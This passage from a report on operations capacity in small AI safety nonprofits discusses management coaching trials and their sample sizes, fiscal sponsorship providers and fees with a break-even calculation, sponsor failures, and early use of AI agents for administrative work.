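The trial compared good advisers with less good ones, so it can't show what a peer group adds compared with having no group. It does suggest that organisers should choose members carefully. Research directors who have never held regular meetings with their staff may reassure each other that such meetings are unnecessary. Including one or two people who have run a well-managed organisation of 50 would probably help.

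In another study of founders, described by De Haan and Nilsson, 36 new technology entrepreneurs in Germany received state-sponsored professional coaching. The coached founders did no better than 57 others on any measure of whether their companies were likely to survive. The study began as a randomised trial, but people dropped out, so the groups were no longer fully random. Survival also depends on customers and money, which a coach can't do much about.

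### Why a small research nonprofit may differ

Coaching could help more than average in a research nonprofit with 20 staff, because many of its managers have never been taught to manage. A researcher who has never given anyone critical feedback has a lot to gain, unlike the German leaders who started with good ratings. Changes also spread quickly in a small organisation. If the director learns to end weak projects earlier, all the staff may notice within a month, whereas a middle manager in a large company can affect only one department.

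Some management problems aren't due to a lack of skill. A coach can persuade a director to delegate the accounts, but she still needs an employee or contractor to do them. A coach with a business background also can't tell her which of two research projects to stop, though he can ask why she has put off the decision.

Support from a supervisor or peers can motivate people to use what they learned in training, according to Barends and colleagues. But a director's only supervisor is a board that may meet four times a year. A peer group could partly fill this gap by asking her every two weeks whether she had the conversation she promised to have. A research lead can get the same encouragement from the director, if the director knows what the course taught.

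Even a modest improvement might justify the time. Suppose the nonprofit has four managers and 16 other staff, and each manager spends 24 hours on a course. That is 96 hours in total, which the nonprofit recovers if each of the other staff avoids six hours of wasted work over the following year. Abandoning one experiment could save more than that. This calculation leaves out the fee and the disruption of taking all four managers away from their teams during a deadline or a hiring round.

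### A test the field could afford

No single AI safety organisation has enough managers to test whether coaching works. In *Coaching as a Developmental Intervention in Organisations*, Grover and Furnham (2016) calculated that a trial needs 52 participants to detect a large effect reliably and 128 to detect a medium one. By the usual calculation, detecting a small effect of 0.2 takes nearly 800 participants. The field has about 1,100 staff in 110 organisations, which would include only about 165 managers if each supervises six people.

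A trial needs fewer managers if it rates them both before and after the coaching or training. If a manager's earlier and later ratings have a correlation of 0.7, the earlier ratings explain 49% of the variation in the later ones (0.7² = 0.49), and the trial needs about half as many managers to detect a medium effect (65 instead of 128). Detecting a small effect would still take about 400, more than twice as many as the whole field seems to have.

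A funder could offer coaching to 65 managers from several dozen organisations and choose at random which half starts in January and which half in July. Everyone would get the coaching, so organisations would have less reason to refuse. Managers from the same organisation should start together, because they would probably tell each other what they learned. Grouping them makes the trial somewhat less precise, so a few more managers would help.

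Direct reports would fill in a five-minute questionnaire in December, June and the following December. In June, only the first group would have had coaching, so a larger improvement in that group would be evidence that it works. By the following December, the second group should have caught up. With four direct reports per manager, the three rounds would take about 65 hours of staff time. At the price of Barnett's trial, the coaching would cost about $146,000, though organisations may already be spending some of that on coaches.

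The questions for employees should be about events, such as "Did your manager tell you something specific to do differently this month?" Politeness and the employee's expectations affect the answer less than they would for "Is your manager good at feedback?" Employees will also know whether their manager has a coach, so their opinions alone could easily be too favourable.

Someone outside the organisations should collect the answers, since a manager with two direct reports could easily guess who had written what. Managers also shouldn't see their ratings until the trial is over. *When upward feedback is not feasible*, by Cioffi, Balducci and Toderi, explains that such ratings help supervisors develop by showing them where their staff see them differently from how they see themselves. If both groups saw the ratings in December, the managers waiting for coaching might improve too, and the coaching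 would look less useful than it is.

The funder could also record how many staff leave and how many hours directors spend on administration. With 65 managers, differences in these numbers could easily be due to chance, but using the same measures in later rounds would make them more informative. Finding no effect in the first round would not rule out a small benefit, but the funder would have less reason to pay for coaching before another operations hire.

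## Shared, outsourced and automated operations work

Some organisations can share or automate operations work instead of hiring another person to do it. A nonprofit with eight staff needs an accountant for a few hours a week and an employment lawyer a few times a year, so it can share both with other organisations. AI agents can now do part of the remaining paperwork. However, these arrangements save the most work in finance, payroll and legal tasks, which organisations can already hire people from outside the field to do, and the least in managing people.

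### What a fiscal sponsor takes over

A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that provides a project's legal home and handles its money and administration for a fee. Under Model A, or comprehensive sponsorship, the project has no separate legal existence. The sponsor receives the project's grants, signs its contracts, runs its payroll, keeps its accounts and files its tax returns. The project's staff become employees of the sponsor, which applies for any work visas they need. Superbloom tells applicants in its *Fiscal Sponsorship Overview* (2026) that it bears full legal liability for a Model A project and has complete control over it.

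The leaders of a fiscally sponsored project still run it day to day. Convergence Analysis, a small research nonprofit that hosts a few outside teams, leaves research, fundraising, recruitment and team management to the project (*Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*). But Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) warns that some sponsors closely oversee a project's activities and restrict its spending.

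Sponsorship helps most at the start, when founders would otherwise spend their first months registering a charity and choosing payroll software. It also lets a project receive grants from foundations that give only to registered charities. A very small American project may not need a sponsor, because a charity that expects no more than $50,000 in funding can apply for tax exemption on a short form.

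### The providers and their prices

Ashgro is a sponsor that specialises in AI safety, according to its *FAQs*. It looks for projects that are temporary or too small to run their own charity, such as one researcher with a grant or a new policy organisation with five staff. American charity law bars its projects from supporting candidates for office and limits their lobbying, so Ashgro suits research better than campaigning.

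Rethink Priorities, a research charity, does more for each project than the usual administration. Its team of five also runs hiring rounds, organises events and trains managers. According to Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects*, by the end of 2025 the team had supported 15 projects and onboarded 114 staff for them, including 42 it had recruited itself. Apollo Research and Epoch, which studies trends in AI, both started there and have since left. Epoch's director says the help freed hundreds of hours. The team had also received 195 expressions of interest, so most projects that ask don't get a place.

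The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) mainly helps university research groups with tasks their universities do slowly or not at all, such as buying equipment and hiring experts. BERI offered this support free to the groups it selected in 2023. It was still hosting projects in May 2025, when it received $56,915 for a workshop on AI governance, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2025). AISafety.com's 2026 resource list, *Founder Toolkit*, includes BERI among the field's fiscal sponsors.

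Impact Ops is an agency, so its clients usually have their own legal entity and buy only the services they need. Its *Lessons learned from two years* reports that between April 2023 and spring 2025 the agency grew from three founders to 11 staff, worked for more than 50 organisations and supported over 80 hiring rounds. METR was an early client. Impact Ops' income over those two years was just over $1 million, or roughly $20,000 per client, which is far less than one salary. The agency was still operating in 2026, when Musyimi advertised a job there running hiring rounds for AI safety clients.

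| Provider | What it offers | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Ashgro | Fiscal sponsorship | Usually 5–10% of a project's revenue |
| Convergence Analysis | Fiscal sponsorship for projects spending at least $100,000 a year | About 7% of spending |
| Rethink Priorities | Fiscal sponsorship with hiring, events and other support | Typically from 14% |
| BERI | Support for university groups; fiscal sponsorship | Free for selected groups in 2023; sponsorship fee unclear |
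| Impact Ops | Accounts, hiring rounds, setting up new entities and other services | Fees paid by each client |

Incubators offer operational help for a shorter time. Constellation gives new organisations four months of funding, operational support and access to its network. Catalyze Impact matches co-founders and provides mentors and seed funding. A researcher may gain more from finding a co-founder who is good at running organisations than from four months of administrative help, because the co-founder stays after the programme ends.

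An agency can also provide specialists to an organisation too small to employ each of them full-time. *How to accelerate your new EA organization*, by a member of Rethink Priorities' special projects team, gives the example of an organisation that needs 2,000 hours of operations work a year, divided equally between compliance, finance, HR and recruiting. It could hire one person to do everything or buy 500 hours from a specialist in each. Few people are good at all four, and those who are tend to be expensive to hire. The author sells such services, but the argument fits what employers report about senior operations searches. The drawback of using specialists is that somebody must brief four contractors and pass information between them, and in a small nonprofit this is usually the director.

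### When a 7% fee is cheaper than a hire

Suppose a sponsored project spends $1.5 million a year. At Convergence's rate of about 7%, it pays its sponsor $105,000. If it left, it would need an operations manager. A salary of $120,000, which is within the range Kairos advertised for a generalist in 2026, comes to about $150,000 after adding a quarter for payroll taxes, benefits and equipment. An independent nonprofit also needs an audit, insurance and legal advice, which might cost another $30,000. If the sponsor does everything the manager would have done, the project saves $75,000 a year by staying.

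The sponsor probably doesn't do all of the manager's work, which would also include recruiting staff, organising retreats and noticing when two researchers have stopped talking to each other. If the sponsor replaces only half of her work, the project saves half of her cost ($75,000) and all of the outside costs ($30,000). These savings total $105,000, which equals the fee, so the project breaks even.

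In general, the break-even budget is (sH + X)/f, where H is the full cost of the hire, s is the share of her work that the sponsor replaces, X is the outside costs and f is the fee. With the same assumed costs, hiring becomes cheaper above these budgets:

| Fee | Sponsor replaces half of the manager's work | Sponsor replaces all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.1 million | $3.6 million |
| 7% | $1.5 million | $2.6 million |
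| 10% | $1.05 million | $1.8 million |
| 14% | $750,000 | $1.3 million |

The most expensive sponsor isn't necessarily the worst value. In 2024, Rethink Priorities expected its seven projects to spend $6.45 million in total, or about $920,000 each. At a 14% fee, an average project would pay $129,000. That is a bad deal if Rethink Priorities does half of an operations manager's work, but a reasonable one if it does nearly all of it, which its longer list of services makes more likely.

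A flat percentage fee becomes harder to justify as a project grows, because the accounts of a $1.5 million project don't take three times as long as those of a $500,000 project. Rethink Charity, whose sponsorship programme has closed, charged larger projects a lower percentage. Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Rethink Charity* lists 7% on the first $200,000, 3.5% on the next $800,000 and 2% after that. A project with $1.5 million would have paid $52,000, about half of what a flat 7% costs. A growing project could ask its sponsor for a similar fee scale before looking for a head of operations.

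The calculation also assumes that a good operations manager is available at $120,000. If the search takes eight months, the director does the work in the meantime, so a sponsor that can start next month is worth more than the table shows.

### Slow decisions and shared risk

A sponsor is responsible for every project it houses, and a lawsuit against one project can harm the others. The sponsor therefore has good reason to be cautious about how projects spend money, hire and travel. A project that wants to make a job offer may have to wait for the sponsor to approve the contract.

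This caution affected projects at Effective Ventures, a pair of linked charities in Britain and the United States. Elizabeth (2023), in *EA orgs' legal structure inhibits risk taking and information sharing*, lists ten or so projects that Effective Ventures housed, including 80,000 Hours, GovAI and BlueDot Impact. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a major donor, collapsed in 2022, the Effective Ventures board told another project, Giving What We Can, to stop its annual drive for donation pledges. Elizabeth cites the project's director, who said the board had made a conservative rule and had no time to consider exceptions. Stopping the drive may well have been sensible, as Elizabeth accepts, but a project with its own board could have decided for itself.

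Sponsors also do little about the shortage of people who can manage. Rethink Priorities will train a project's managers and help with performance reviews, which is more than most sponsors offer. But neither it nor any agency will meet junior researchers every week and tell them when their experiments aren't working.

### When the sponsor closes or sheds its projects

In late 2023, Effective Ventures announced that all its projects would have to become independent. Its *EV updates* explains that the charities had just paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, as much as they had received from FTX in 2022, and that the crisis had made the disadvantages of centralisation much clearer. The charities expected the separation to take one to two years.

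Leaving took longer for at least one project. The Centre for Effective Altruism planned to leave on 1 July 2025, according to Caleb, Zach and Oscar's *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, but it was still there when it reviewed the year in *Building sustainable momentum* (2026). Leaving was also expensive. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism* (2024) records a grant of $460,000 for the costs of the move, and Open Philanthropy made a second grant to the American charity.

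The centre also had to replace the operations work its sponsor had done. In *CEA is spinning out of Effective Ventures*, it said it was looking forward to building its own operations team. Sponsored projects had put off such hires for years, and then several well-known ones needed operations staff in the same period, which probably made good candidates harder to find. Some of the sponsor's expertise remained available through Impact Ops, an agency whose three founders had worked in operations at Effective Ventures. It later helped Giving What We Can to leave the sponsor.

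A sponsor can also lose a project's money. The Federation of Neighborhood Centers, a century-old Philadelphia charity, charged the community groups it sponsored 10% of their grants. One client says the charity had about 45 projects when she joined and over 100 when she left. Philadelphia Magazine's *Why Are So Many Philadelphia Nonprofits Falling Apart?* (2026) reports that investigators found the charity had too few systems for that many groups and had begun to pay its own expenses with their money. Staff at some groups went unpaid. The programme closed at the end of 2025, and WHYY's *‘We have to save ourselves’* reports that 24 groups had lost $426,081.

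Those groups had little control over the money because under Model A it legally belongs to the sponsor (Nonprofit Brief, *Who Owns the Money in a Fiscally Sponsored Project?*, 2026). AI safety sponsors are much smaller, and nothing suggests that any of them has done this. But projects should still ask how a sponsor keeps their funds separate from its own, and check its statements against their own records. Funders can help by paying in instalments. If a $1.5 million annual grant is paid quarterly, at most about $375,000 of new money is at risk at once.

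Even when an organisation closes in an orderly way, someone has to take over its work. The Meridian Institute, which managed a research fund for the large AI companies and several philanthropists, announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, then took over the fund, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

### What AI agents do so far

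Most of the evidence on AI agents in operations is short descriptions by people who like using them. In 2025, Impact Ops reported notable success with AI tools in accounting. It also used AI to make donor background checks cheaper for a think tank, and expected AI to help with recruitment soon. It gave no figures for hours saved or mistakes made. When Kairos used an agent to trace its former participants, staff still checked every result by hand.

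Agents improved a good deal in 2026. Claude Cowork, which Anthropic launched that January, can work across a person's spreadsheets, messages and email, so it can carry out multi-step tasks instead of only drafting text. In *Operations at Whop on using Claude to ship product & automate ops*, Asplund interviewed the head of operations at an online marketplace, who uses Claude to onboard and track partners. Though not an engineer, this person also changes the company's software and says some changes now take about an hour instead of several weeks. People still make the final decisions. This is a single interview with an enthusiast at a technology company, and a research nonprofit has fewer partners to onboard and probably messier records.

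Automation may save less work than it seems to, for example in recruiting. An agent could read hundreds of applications in minutes, but it would often be grading text that another model wrote. Someone still has to design a work test, call a former manager and persuade the best candidate to accept. A year after Impact Ops predicted that AI would help, it was advertising for a senior recruiter. Demand for its hiring rounds may have grown faster than the tools improved, so the vacancy doesn't show that the tools failed.

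### Fewer junior posts or scarcer managers

People disagree about whether automation will reduce the need for operations staff or make good managers more valuable, but it could do both. Suppose a nonprofit of 30 people has three operations staff, who each spend 28 hours a week on routine administration and 12 on managing people and making decisions. If AI agents halve the routine work, they save 42 hours a week, slightly more than one full-time post. The nonprofit then needs only two operations staff, and their judgement matters more because management and decisions make up 46% of the remaining work, up from 30%.

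A nonprofit of five with one operations manager saves only 14 hours. It still needs her, because someone has to notice when the agent misclassifies an employee as a contractor, which can lead to fines and back pay. Agents may instead let founders delay their first operations hire, which saves money but leaves the founders to check the agents' work.

Junior posts are most at risk. Ashgro said in a 2025 job advertisement that its new operations hire would start with very basic tasks and work up to problems described only in general terms. An AI agent may soon be able to do the basic tasks. But if an organisation stops hiring junior operations staff, it will have nobody to promote in five years, as with junior researchers.

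The evidence that AI raises the value of seniority is mainly about research roles, where MATS's interviewees expected to need fewer junior staff. Operations could follow the same pattern, though nobody has measured it. If agents help six researchers run twice as many experiments, their manager will have twice as many results to discuss and more projects to stop. An agent could summarise the results, but she would still have to decide which projects to stop and tell the researchers.
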